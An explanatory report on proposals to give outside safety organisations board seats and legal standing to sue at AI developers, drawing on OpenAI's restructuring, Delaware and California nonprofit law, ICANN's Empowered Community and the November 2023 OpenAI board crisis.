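# Board seats and rights to sue for outside safety organisations at AI companies

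## What is proposed and what gap it would fill

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have made promises that most companies do not make. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Anthropic's mission, as TIME reported in 2024, is to ensure that "transformative AI helps people and society flourish". Both companies have put these aims into legal documents, but almost nobody outside the companies can ask a court to enforce them.

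One proposal for closing this gap would give outside organisations a seat on the developer's board and a legal right to sue when the developer breaks its commitments. These organisations would be safety, civil-society or research groups that the developer neither owns nor controls.

A board seat brings information and a vote. A director can ask for test results, release plans and contracts that outsiders learn of late or never, and can argue about a decision before the company makes it. But the rest of the board can outvote a lone director. A right to sue would let the organisation take the dispute to a judge, who can order the company to act or to stop. However, an outside plaintiff may not know that the company has broken a promise, or may be unable to prove it. The seat is therefore meant to provide the information, and the possibility of a suit is meant to give the other directors a reason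 to listen to a colleague they could otherwise ignore.

### Boards, duties and standing

A corporation acts through its board, a small group of directors who appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest transactions and oversee the business. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, can sometimes remove them, and accept or reject fundamental transactions the directors propose, but they do not manage the business themselves. The Delaware Supreme Court has described shareholders' control as often "latent and indirect". Delaware's courts matter here because OpenAI and Anthropic, like many large American companies, incorporated in that state.

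Directors owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its purpose. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before making a decision. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own, so a director breaches it if she steers a contract to her own firm on terms that are poor for the corporation. Courts seldom second-guess an honest and informed business decision, even one that turns out badly.

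A duty can be enforced in court only by someone with standing, which is the legal right to sue over it. If the plaintiff lacks standing, the judge will dismiss the case without considering whether the directors did wrong. When directors harm their own corporation, the corporation is the injured party, and its board normally decides whether it sues. The board is reluctant to sue its own members, so the law allows derivative suits, in which a shareholder (or, in some nonprofits, a member) sues on the corporation's behalf. Any money recovered goes to the corporation.

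The usual arrangement works well enough in an ordinary company, where directors run the business for the shareholders' benefit and shareholders, who lose money when directors misbehave, can sue.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors serve the charitable purpose set out in its founding documents, and the law requires its assets to be used for that purpose. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", and it made the attorney general, the state's chief law officer, responsible for protecting the beneficiaries. California has a similar rule. The San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025) quotes the statute that gives California's attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts, and explains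 that this authority covers charities incorporated elsewhere that do business in the state. With narrow exceptions, the people a charity exists to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are everybody, cannot sue it themselves.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public aim in its charter. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. The affected people and the public benefit's intended beneficiaries cannot sue to enforce this duty. According to the San Francisco Foundation's letter, only shareholders can enforce it, and even Delaware's attorney general cannot. The letter's footnote for this claim has the placeholder "CITE" instead of a source. However, Not for Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and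 nonprofit groups, cites the relevant sections of the Delaware code for the same rule in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The campaign's earlier letter, of May 2025, said that the shareholder must hold a significant stake and that no such enforcement case had been reported in the more than ten years since Delaware created the PBC.

Campaigners against OpenAI's plans had reason to portray the PBC as weak, but Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, took much the same view despite having the opposite interest. "To my knowledge, there's no way for the public interest to sue you," he told TIME, and he said the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate". A PBC's directors can put safety ahead of profit with less fear of a shareholder suit, but if they put profit first, only investors can object in court, and they will usually have gained from the choice.

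### OpenAI's structure before October 2025

For six years OpenAI combined a nonprofit with a business. It had raised about $130 million in donations, but this was too little for the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. In the open letter that began the campaign in April 2025, Not for Private Gain (2025) listed the safeguards OpenAI announced when it set up the subsidiary. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors' returns were capped, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

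Two features made the mission enforceable. The subsidiary's operating agreement, a contract that every investor and employee accepted, ranked the mission above any obligation to make a profit. The nonprofit also had full management control of the subsidiary through an entity it wholly owned. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could supervise the nonprofit as a charity, so their oversight could also extend to the business it ran.

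In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC that would run the business by itself, leaving the nonprofit with shares and a charitable programme in health care, education and science. It retreated in May 2025, promising that the nonprofit would keep control. Michael Dorff, a law professor, and Tyler Whitmer, of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, thought the promise fell short. In *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* (2025), they pointed out that even a director whom the nonprofit appoints may lawfully choose profit over purpose once she sits on a PBC's board. The attorneys general could then find themselves "commanding a body that lacks the power to execute their judgment". OpenAI completed the change on negotiated terms in October 2025, after Delaware's attorney general finished a review that had lasted more than a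 year (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

### Tallarita's case for outside enforcers

Even the old structure, which put the mission first and left attorneys general to enforce it, relied on public officials to act. The corporate-law scholar Roberto Tallarita examined that reliance in a March 2024 article on the lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early funder, had just brought against the company.

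Tallarita starts from the premise that nobody can effectively enforce a social purpose in a traditional company. Boards proclaim their responsibility while investors press them toward profit. AI developers therefore tried to shield their boards from investors. OpenAI used its nonprofit, Anthropic a trust that elects some of its directors, and DeepMind an independent ethics board that it made a condition of its sale to Google in 2014. Such shielding is hard because developers need enormous sums and investors want control in return. Tallarita takes the failed dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 as a demonstration of this difficulty.

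If the shield works perfectly, it protects the board from the only people who had both a reason and a right to sue it, its investors. The arrangement does not specify who will hold the board to its mission instead.

A contract with donors can restrain a board only in part. Musk claimed to be enforcing a "founding agreement", and Tallarita doubts that it was a contract at all. A careful donor could write a real one that forbids particular acts, such as licensing technology to for-profit firms or granting executives stock options. But no contract can settle in advance which chief executive to hire, when to fire her, or how to weigh safety against revenue in a case nobody foresaw. A company bound by very detailed terms could not compete, and some of the terms might be invalid. The board will therefore keep wide discretion, so much depends on who its members are and what outside pressure they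 feel.

Tallarita bases his remedy on two further obstacles to Musk's suit. Musk knew little about what happened inside OpenAI and had to guess at the rest, so Tallarita calls for developers to disclose as much as public companies do about ownership, pay, finances and major contracts. Musk also invoked fiduciary duties that, in a nonprofit, typically only attorneys general can enforce, and Tallarita writes that attorneys general are "too busy and understaffed to police nonprofit organizations". He concludes that a developer's commitment becomes credible only when outsiders have "actionable powers and strong incentives" to enforce it. He takes this idea from James Madison, who wanted ambition to counteract ambition in government because good character could not be relied on.

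Tallarita gives no staffing figures for the claim about attorneys general, the one that later events test most directly. Two state offices went on to spend over a year on OpenAI, and *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) reports that California's office has since confirmed an ongoing investigation of the company. So officials can find time for one very famous charity, at least when dozens of organisations are petitioning them. It is less clear that they could monitor safety decisions month after month at several companies, and they would have no charitable purpose to enforce at a PBC without a controlling nonprofit.

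The harder half of Tallarita's conclusion concerns incentives. When corporate planners want outsiders to monitor a company for the sake of profit, they tie the outsiders' pay to the company's goals. A safety organisation earns nothing by persuading a judge to delay a model. It would sue to serve its purpose and satisfy its donors, and those motives may or may not sustain it through years of litigation against a far richer opponent. Tallarita does not say how to solve this problem, which he allows is "perhaps insoluble", and he does not propose board seats or any other specific instrument.

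### What campaigners have asked for

Not for Private Gain came closest to turning this kind of argument into specific terms. The signatories of its April 2025 letter, who included the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, asked the two attorneys general to stop the restructuring. They also wanted at least three groups to be able to enforce OpenAI's duty to put its mission first: the attorneys general, OpenAI's directors and "parties with a special interest". In charity law, parties with a special interest are those whose stake differs from the general public's, and a safety organisation might try to qualify as one. The signatories also wanted most directors to have no direct or indirect personal interest in the for-profit business, and the board to have expertise, staff, a budget and prompt answers from management. These conditions would not reserve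 a seat for any outside organisation or let one choose a director.

The May letter narrowed the request, because OpenAI had by then conceded some form of nonprofit control. Not for Private Gain asked that the PBC's certificate of incorporation impose a primary fiduciary duty to the mission and to OpenAI's Charter (its published statement of principles), ranking above shareholders' interests. It also asked the attorneys general to require one of two ways of enforcing that duty. OpenAI could give the nonprofit contractual powers over the PBC as strong as its existing powers over the subsidiary, including the power to fire directors and executives. Or it could write into the certificate an alternative enforcement regime "at least as independent and robust" as the attorneys general's own oversight.

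The letter does not name an enforcer for that alternative. A month later, Dorff and Whitmer, who had both signed it, proposed the attorneys general or "an independent commission of subject-matter experts in AI". They said the enforcer should be truly independent and have the resources and incentives to protect the public interest, which is nearly Tallarita's formula. This demand covers the right to sue, or something close to it. They did not say who would appoint the commission, who would pay for it, or whether it would go to court or issue orders itself.

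The second campaign began with concern over OpenAI's charitable assets. In April 2025, more than 50 members of a coalition of California foundations, unions and civic groups, now called EyesOnOpenAI, petitioned the state's attorney general. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) has three stated goals: to halt the restructuring while the attorney general dealt with the abuse of charitable assets, to account for the full value of those assets, and to transfer them to one or more separate nonprofits under "a genuinely independent board of directors". The model was California's treatment of nonprofit health insurers in the 1990s. When Blue Cross of California moved most of its managed-care business into a for-profit subsidiary, officials pressed it into funding two new foundations with stock and cash worth over $3 billion. Public Citizen, a national consumer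 group, made a comparable demand for payment to a new charity, which it described as "completely separate from OpenAI". In its reply to the California petition in May, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

A later version of the coalition's request, in Nonprofit Quarterly's paraphrase, went further. A transparent process would select the new nonprofit's board, which would have authority to monitor OpenAI's commercial operations and enforce oversight. This is the closest any of the campaigners came to proposing board seats for outside safety organisations, but the independent directors would govern a separate organisation and have no vote at OpenAI. Orson Aguilar, the coalition's co-chair, said in August 2025 that the public "deserves a seat at the table", but he was not asking for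 a directorship. He said it in connection with a joint letter about transparency, which Encode, an AI policy group, helped to publicise.

The coalition also did not seek a right to sue for itself. Its members wrote in January 2025 that they were confident "only the Office of the Attorney General" could achieve what they wanted. In May 2026, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), they asked the same office for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a new review of whether its governance guards against conflicts of interest. Two months later, Aguilar and Bracy urged the federal securities regulator to pause OpenAI's planned initial public offering, or attach conditions to it, until the company fully disclosed its governance risks.

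None of these demands combines a board seat for an outside organisation with a right for that organisation to sue. The full proposal draws on several sources. Tallarita gives the reason for empowering outsiders, Not for Private Gain and two of its signatories contribute the independent enforcer, and EyesOnOpenAI contributes the independently chosen board with a brief to monitor the business. The seat on the developer's own board has the least support because none of them asked for it, so none has specified how many seats there should be or which organisations should fill them.

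## How an outside organisation gets a board seat and what it can do with it

Two law professors at the University of Minnesota, McDonnell and Rozenshtein, had already raised the idea of such a seat in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024). They pointed out that some businesses let people other than shareholders choose directors: workers in worker cooperatives, customers in credit unions and farmers in agricultural cooperatives. They suggested that an AI developer could likewise let AI safety organisations appoint part of its board, but did not specify how this would work.

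An outside organisation can get a board seat through a contract, a special class of share, a right in a nonprofit's bylaws, or a statute. All of these except a statute need the developer's agreement. They also differ in who can take the seat away, which matters most when the director comes into conflict with the company.

### Seats by contract or by share

OpenAI once gave a board seat to a donor. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with catastrophic risks, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid in equal parts over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work jointly with one other director. Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement after OpenAI asked about funding for safety research, and expected the partnership to do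 more good than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and basic research.

When Musk left the board in early 2018, OpenAI listed Karnofsky as one of four directors. The other three, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, were co-founders and could outvote him whenever they agreed. There is little evidence of what he achieved. In an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter credited him with getting OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but conceded that a director's influence is hard to isolate. Someone in the discussion also recalled that Altman offered the seat as a friendly invitation, not to close a deal.

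Open Philanthropy did not say in its published account who could remove Karnofsky or choose his successor. It planned to review the grant more fully after three years and consider renewing it then. A seat tied to a grant will probably end with the grant, because a donor who has paid in full has no further payments to withhold. A stronger contract would let the organisation name each successor, bar the company from removing its nominee without cause, and stay in force after the payments end. The parties could still agree to end such a contract, and a company that regretted it could offer the organisation money to do so.

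Few safety organisations could now buy such a contract. Microsoft invested $10 billion in early 2023, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter. That is more than 300 times the size of the grant.

A special class of share is more durable. Investors are used to the idea, since venture capitalists typically buy preferred stock and often take board seats as well. A company can also create a class to elect directors, as Anthropic did for the trust that chooses part of its board. The right to elect directors belongs to whoever holds the share, so it survives any particular director's departure. The company could remove that right by amending its charter, so an outside organisation would want a term that forbids changes to its class without its consent.

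### ICANN's Empowered Community

A nonprofit's bylaws can give an outside body the right to choose directors. ICANN (the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers), the California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, has taken this further than most nonprofits.

ICANN used to perform some of its functions under a contract with the United States government, which many people saw as the body that could hold ICANN to its commitments. When that contract was about to end, a working group of ICANN's stakeholders had to find another enforcer. CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 01* (2016) sets out the group's final proposal and explains why the group changed its mind twice before reaching it.

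The group first proposed making the stakeholder bodies members of ICANN, and then proposed a single member that would act for them all. California law gives a nonprofit's members powers that they cannot waive, including the power to dissolve the corporation. Commenters feared that nobody could adequately restrain a member from using those powers. The final proposal therefore made the stakeholders' joint body a designator, which can appoint and remove directors. BTW Media's *Sixteen voting directors and the scale of global claims* explains that, under California's Corporations Code, a right to choose directors does not by itself make anyone a member.

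According to ICANNWiki's *CCWG-Accountability Work Stream 1*, the group's lawyers had advised that a designator, with its narrower status, could not do everything the stakeholders wanted. For example, it has no statutory right to inspect the corporation's books. ICANN's board also objected. In an October 2015 message reproduced by Domain Mondo, its chair, Steve Crocker, extended the board's objections from the single member to the designator. To make up for the designator's missing rights, the working group wrote them into "Fundamental Bylaws", which the board cannot change without the stakeholders' approval.

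The new body, the Empowered Community, began work in October 2016. It is an association of five groups representing regional address registries, managers of country domains, organisations concerned with generic domains such as .com, individual internet users, and governments. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers*, it formally appoints 15 of the 16 voting directors, but it must accept the nominating bodies' choices. It can remove any of the 15 and reject budgets and ordinary bylaw changes. Fundamental bylaw changes require its consent. Before taking office, each of these directors signs a resignation letter that takes effect automatically if the community removes her.

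The community can also go to court to enforce its rights, and ICANN has agreed not to argue that the association lacks the legal personality to sue. If the board breaches the bylaws, the community can start an independent review, a form of arbitration in which the panel should rule within six months. ICANN pays for these community reviews, including the lawyers and technical experts, which removes part of the incentive problem that Tallarita left unsolved. If the community wins, the board must comply within 30 days. If the board rejects the ruling, the community can ask a court to enforce it.

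Stakeholders have seldom tried to use these powers against the board. They first tried in June 2025, nearly nine years after the powers took effect, when the committee for individual users challenged ICANN's delay of a review of its own accountability. Domain Incite's *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails* reported that no other group supported the challenge and that the country-domain managers objected because they wanted to rethink the whole system of reviews before starting another one. In June 2026 the same committee tried to reject a bylaw change about the timing of such reviews. The Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) records that the committee gave notice on 1 June and that the attempt was over by 9 June, again with no supporters.

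BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member* argues that the powers are real despite these failures. The community approved fundamental bylaw changes in 2023 and July 2026 that could not have taken effect without its approval. The designers deliberately set the thresholds high. Recalling the whole board requires the support of four of the five groups, with no more than one against. Removing a director nominated by one group requires the support of three-quarters of that group. Such rules prevent one faction from capturing the corporation, but they also prevent a group without allies from using its right. Several safety organisations sharing a seat would face the same trade-off.

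ICANN is also an easier case than an AI developer because it has no investors, and its staff hold no shares that a cautious decision could make worthless. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so a designator's rights there would depend on Delaware law and the nonprofit's own documents rather than on California's rules.

### Seats required by law

A seat created by statute doesn't need the developer's consent, and only the legislature can withdraw it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein discuss a federal charter that every AI developer would need in order to operate. The regulator could attach governance requirements to the charter and revoke it if a company behaved unsafely enough. McDonnell and Rozenshtein would let the government appoint one or a few directors but not a majority, and they mention directors chosen by AI safety organisations as an alternative. They compare the idea to a proposal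 to give bank regulators a "golden share" (a share with special control rights) in the most important banks.

A company that voluntarily accepts outside directors may lose investors and engineers to competitors that have not. A national law requiring every developer to accept them would remove that disadvantage within the country, though developers could still move abroad.

The legislature would still need a way to pick the organisations or their nominees. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests that AI companies could fill an oversight board with randomly chosen members of the public, or have a randomly chosen group elect the board from a list of nominees. The second method would suit technical work better because safety organisations could nominate qualified people. Neither the company nor the government would choose among the nominees.

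### What an appointed director owes

A director owes her duties to the corporation, not to the organisation that sent her, however she joined the board. ICANN's bylaws, for example, require directors to act in what they reasonably believe are ICANN's best interests and "not as representatives" of their nominators or employers.

How far a director can act on an outside organisation's safety concerns depends on the corporation's purpose. A director of a charity devoted to safe AI can vote to delay a dangerous model because the charity's purpose calls for it. A director of a public benefit corporation must balance safety against shareholders' returns, even if the organisation that nominated her cares only about safety. That organisation may decline to nominate her again, or remove her if it has that power, but it cannot bind her vote. An organisation negotiating for a seat should therefore care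 about the purpose clause as much as the seat.

Confidentiality is a bigger problem, because the full proposal relies on the board seat as a source of the information a plaintiff would need. At ICANN, every director may inspect and copy all the corporation's records at any reasonable time, subject to procedures that protect confidential material. But directors are given this access to govern the corporation. A director who passed a worrying test result to her nominating organisation so that its lawyers could prepare a case would risk breaching her duties.

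Under ICANN's rules, some of its advisory bodies send non-voting liaisons to the board. A liaison attends meetings, joins the discussion and receives board papers. She may use the papers to consult the body that sent her, under conditions that the board sets. A safety organisation might learn more from a liaison than from a director, but it would give up the vote.

The other way is to give information rights to the organisation itself. The ICANN working group recommended that any one stakeholder group be able to inspect the accounting records and board minutes, and that any three be able to demand an independent audit of suspected fraud or gross mismanagement. The inspection right generally does not cover underlying documents such as invoices. A safety organisation with the same right would see test results only if the minutes mentioned them, so its agreement would have to list safety evaluations,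 incident reports and release plans.

Conflicts of interest also need rules. ICANN's directors declare their affiliations at least once a year and may not vote on a matter in which they have a material and direct financial interest. A safety organisation's nominee will seldom have such an interest, but personal ties are common in a small field. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure let readers judge those ties, but it did not make Karnofsky more independent of the staff he was to oversee.

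If the organisation sued the developer, its nominee would have ties to both sides, and the other directors could reasonably exclude her from discussions of the case. ICANN reduces this problem by barring anyone who represents a stakeholder group in the Empowered Community's administration from sitting on the board at the same time. A safety organisation with both a board seat and a right to sue could adopt the same rule, so that its director never takes part in deciding whether to sue.

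### The votes on a board of seven

An outside group needs enough board seats to do more than argue. Suppose a developer has seven directors and follows ICANN's ordinary rules, under which a majority of directors is a quorum and a majority of those present decides. If all seven attend, a motion needs four votes to pass.

| Outside seats | What they can pass alone | What they can block alone | What a veto on listed safety decisions adds |
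|---|---|---|---|
| One | Nothing | Only a decision taken without a meeting, which needs everyone's written consent | The power to stop any listed decision |
| Three | Nothing | Motions that need two-thirds of the board (five votes) | The power to stop any listed decision, even if the other four agree |
| Four | Any ordinary motion, including the choice of chief executive | Any motion | Protection if one of the four changes sides |

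A single outsider decides the result only when the other six split evenly. Three outsiders need one ally to pass a motion, and they can defeat one if any of the other four abstains or stays away. Walking out in protest would hurt them, because the remaining four would still be a quorum and could pass a motion with only three votes. Four outsiders could prevent the board from meeting by staying away.

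The rule for removing directors can matter as much as the number of seats. On a board of four insiders and three outsiders, the insiders can dismiss all three outsiders if removal takes only a simple majority. ICANN's board can remove a director without cause only if three-quarters of all its directors agree. On a board of seven, that rule would require six votes, so the other directors could remove a lone outsider but not either of two outsiders who support each other.

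A veto matters most to a small minority on a board. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes a federal tax ruling on a teacher-training joint venture between a university and a for-profit company. Each side chose three of the six directors, so neither could outvote the other. But the university alone had the right to approve the curriculum, the training materials, the instructors and the standards for completing a course, so it did not need to win a board vote on the matters that made the venture educational. A safety organisation could ask for the same right over a short list of decisions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, also separates safety decisions from ordinary business, although OpenAI's own directors sit on it.

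A veto would let one outsider prevent a release, but it could not make the company withdraw a model already in use, hire more safety staff or repeat a test. The list of decisions subject to the veto can partly correct for this by requiring the company to seek fresh approval at intervals to keep a model in use, which the outsider could refuse.

### November 2023 and "amoral drift"

Four friendly votes give formal control, but OpenAI's board found in November 2023 that this was not enough. The directors who voted to dismiss Altman, most of whom had no stake in the for-profit business, appear to have concluded that they could no longer supervise him. Helen Toner, one of them, said afterwards that the decision was about the board's ability to oversee the company, not a desire to slow its work.

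Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to resign. Microsoft, which owned 49 percent of the subsidiary it had invested in, hired Altman and Brockman and promised jobs to everyone else. Altman returned as chief executive about a week after his dismissal. Only one of the independent directors who had voted against him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting seat on the board, which it later gave up.

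The Harvard Law Review chapter explains these events with a theory that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales first applied to publicly traded companies. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a socially responsible company and make it more profitable by polluting. Each small shareholder knows that her own decision will not determine the outcome, so she feels little responsibility for it and sells. Boards that foresee such a bid abandon their social aims before it arrives, to keep control. Directors who wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise profit do the same even without a bidder. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift".

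OpenAI had no dispersed shareholders, and its investors could not elect the nonprofit's board. The chapter argues that the pressure on the board came from "superstakeholders", people and firms that own a share of future profits and also supply something essential to the company. OpenAI's employees held equity that was rising fast in value. A share sale in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. After Altman's dismissal, outside investors began to withdraw from deals that would have let employees sell their shares. Microsoft supplied the computing power, and Altman had said that losing access to its servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed".

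The chapter describes its account as speculation. Employees may have acted from loyalty to Altman, or because the board explained itself badly, and evidence that they stood to lose money does not prove why they signed. For board design, however, their motive matters less than their threat to leave, because directors cannot run an AI developer whose researchers have left.

A supporter of outside seats could reply that the 2023 directors had no outside backing or court order. The point about backing is a good one, because OpenAI's board chose its own successors. When directors left under pressure, nobody outside could insist on replacements who shared their concerns. If an outside organisation had held the right to fill those seats, it could have appointed new directors the next day. Altman might still have returned, but he would have faced a board that he and the staff had not helped shape.

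A court remedy would have helped less. The board already had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and directors are among the few people who can sue over a nonprofit's purpose, as the next section explains. No judge could have ordered the employees to stay or Microsoft to keep investing. A court order might do more in a smaller dispute. Employees have less reason to resign over a three-month delay than over the loss of a popular chief executive, and managers can tell investors they had to obey the order. This suggests that outside power is more likely to hold when it covers a few specified safety decisions than when it includes choosing who runs the company.

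Denmark's experience gives some reason to doubt that drift is inevitable. Nonprofit foundations control many businesses there, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that these companies generally do as well financially as their ordinary competitors, often with less risk and more stability. There is less evidence on their social performance. The Harvard chapter accepts that these structures can work, but stresses that AI developers depend unusually heavily on scarce engineers and large technology companies.

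The chapter proposes changing what the superstakeholders stand to gain. A developer could grant employees more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if accidents occurred. It could also issue bonds that convert into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute everyone else's holdings. The chapter acknowledges that safety is hard to measure, that some harms may appear long after the shares have vested, and that few investors would buy such bonds. Because whoever measured safety would also influence everyone's pay, the chapter would give that job to a referee outside the board, such as Anthropic's trust. Outside directors could also measure safety if the developer gave them their own staff and budget.

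### Worker chambers and two-tier boards

Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist at the University of Louvain, wants to give employees more power over AI developers. In *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (Ferreras, 2025), she argues that regulators learn about new AI systems later than the industry and understand them less well. Car safety could rely on fixed devices such as seat belts because everyone knew what a car was for. But AI developers keep revising both their methods and their aims, so Ferreras wants ethical judgement to be part of every decision they make. She thinks the workers who build the systems are best placed to provide it.

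Ferreras proposes a second chamber, elected by the workers, beside the shareholders' board. The two chambers would choose the top managers together, and each could veto the company's main strategic decisions. This goes well beyond German law, under which workers at large companies elect half of the supervisory board, the body that oversees management. The shareholders' side chooses the chair, who breaks ties, so German worker directors get information and a hearing but cannot block a decision that all the shareholder directors support. Ferreras gives no measurements of how worker directors have changed companies' behaviour. The German example shows that large companies can operate with elected worker directors, but not that such directors make a company more careful.

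The events of November 2023 are a difficulty for Ferreras's proposal. If OpenAI's employees had held a veto over the choice of chief executive, they would presumably have used it to keep Altman. Ferreras can point to current and former AI workers who have publicly warned about their own companies and complained that confidentiality agreements silence them. How a company pays its staff may affect which of these groups is larger. According to the Harvard chapter, people on a plain salary tend to prefer a stable employer, while people with shares gain from risky bets that succeed. A workers' chamber might therefore be cautious at a company that paid in cash and reckless at one that paid in equity. An outside organisation that owned no shares in the developer would not have that incentive, but it would know less about the systems than the people who build them.

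A separate board for technical questions would be a more natural place for an outside safety organisation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Carter, 2026), a note in the Brooklyn Law Review, proposes that Delaware create a new type of company, the "Artificial Intelligence Corporation". Carter adapts the German model, dividing authority between a management board and a technical oversight board. The law would also set mandatory gates in the development of AI systems and turn voluntary safety commitments into statutory duties.

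If outside organisations chose some members of the technical board, their nominees could concentrate on safety and would not have to outvote directors who were also worried about revenue. Employees could still threaten to leave, as in 2023. A developer that disliked the technical board could also incorporate in another state, unless Delaware's law applied to every AI developer doing business in Delaware or other states passed the same law.

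## Who can sue today when a nonprofit developer strays from its purpose

Charity law gives very few people standing to sue when a nonprofit abandons its purpose. If a director loses a vote on safety and believes the board has abandoned that purpose, she can take her complaint to court only if she has standing. The same applies to the organisation that nominated her.

### Why the public cannot sue and the attorney general can

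If a grandmother sets up a private trust for two grandchildren and the trustee spends the money on himself, the grandchildren can sue him. They are easy to identify, and the loss is theirs. A charity's beneficiaries are a large and changing group, and none of them has a right to any particular share. OpenAI's nonprofit has a mission to benefit all of humanity, so a rule that let its beneficiaries sue would let anyone sue.

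If anyone could sue a charity for straying from its purpose, the charity would have to pay for its defence with money meant for that purpose, and different plaintiffs could ask judges for contradictory orders. One group might sue OpenAI for releasing models too quickly while another sued it for holding them back. The law therefore gives the claim to the attorney general, who acts for the public as a whole and decides which complaints justify a lawsuit. Delaware's Court of Chancery recognised this role in *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), a dispute between the state's attorney general and a medical charity over who would control the charity after its founder and sole trustee died.

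California's courts reach a similar result by treating a charitable corporation's assets as if they were held in trust. The San Francisco Foundation's April 2025 petition relies on this rule and quotes the purpose in OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation. The nonprofit was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that "will benefit the public", and would seek to make the technology open source "when applicable". This stated purpose does not mention safety, so a plaintiff who objected to a dangerous release would have to argue that the release did not benefit the public, or rely on later documents that explicitly promise safety.

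OpenAI later removed the open-source commitment. The petition argues that money donated before the change, and the products developed with it, remained bound to the original purpose. If that is right, a charity can't release those assets from an earlier commitment by rewriting its certificate, but someone with standing still has to sue to enforce it.

### Relators and members in California

Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code lists who can sue over a breach of a charitable trust: the corporation, a member acting in its name, an officer, a director, or a person with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets. The attorney general can also sue, as can anyone to whom he grants relator status. Any other plaintiff must notify the attorney general, who may join the case.

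If outside organisations chose most of the board, their nominees could vote for the nonprofit itself to sue a former executive or a business partner. But section 5142 lets a judge cancel a contract or stop its performance only if every party to the contract is in the case and doing so would be fair. The judge also cannot take either step if one party has already given value in good faith without knowing of the restriction on the charity's assets. An AI developer's largest commitments are contracts with investors and suppliers of computing power, so these protections could stop a plaintiff from undoing much of its business.

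A relator is a private party who sues in the state's name with the attorney general's permission. To get permission, the party submits a proposed complaint and the grounds for it, and the attorney general considers whether the claim is sound and whether the suit would serve the public. If permission is granted, the relator usually pays for the case, but the attorney general keeps control of it and can take it over or end it.

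A safety organisation that became a relator would no longer have a standing problem, and it would supply the staff and money that Tallarita thought attorneys general lacked. However, it can only ask the attorney general for permission to sue. An attorney general who has already negotiated terms with a developer may be reluctant to let somebody else challenge those terms in the state's name.

A member can sue in the corporation's name, much as a shareholder does in a derivative suit. She must have been a member when the disputed transaction took place, and must first try to persuade the board to act or explain why she did not. Members must have voting rights under the nonprofit's articles or bylaws, such as the right to vote for directors, so paying a subscription and receiving a newsletter is not enough. OpenAI's board has chosen its own successors, so there have been no voting members who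 could sue.

ICANN's stakeholders chose to be designators rather than members, but section 5142 does not list designators among those who can sue. A safety organisation that became a designator would therefore need a written right to sue, like the one ICANN's community obtained.

### Directors, before and after they lose their seats

The leading California case on directors began when a Los Angeles college that trained osteopaths decided to become a conventional medical school. A minority of its trustees, who served as directors, sued the majority for abandoning the college's purpose. The majority argued that only the attorney general could bring such a case.

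In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let the minority directors sue. The court reasoned that an attorney general may not hear of wrongdoing inside a charity, may not know the charity well enough to see how much the wrongdoing matters, and has other work to do. Directors know the charity and already have a duty to protect it. Because there are few of them, letting them sue does not expose the charity to claims from the whole public. The legislature later wrote directors' standing into section 5142.

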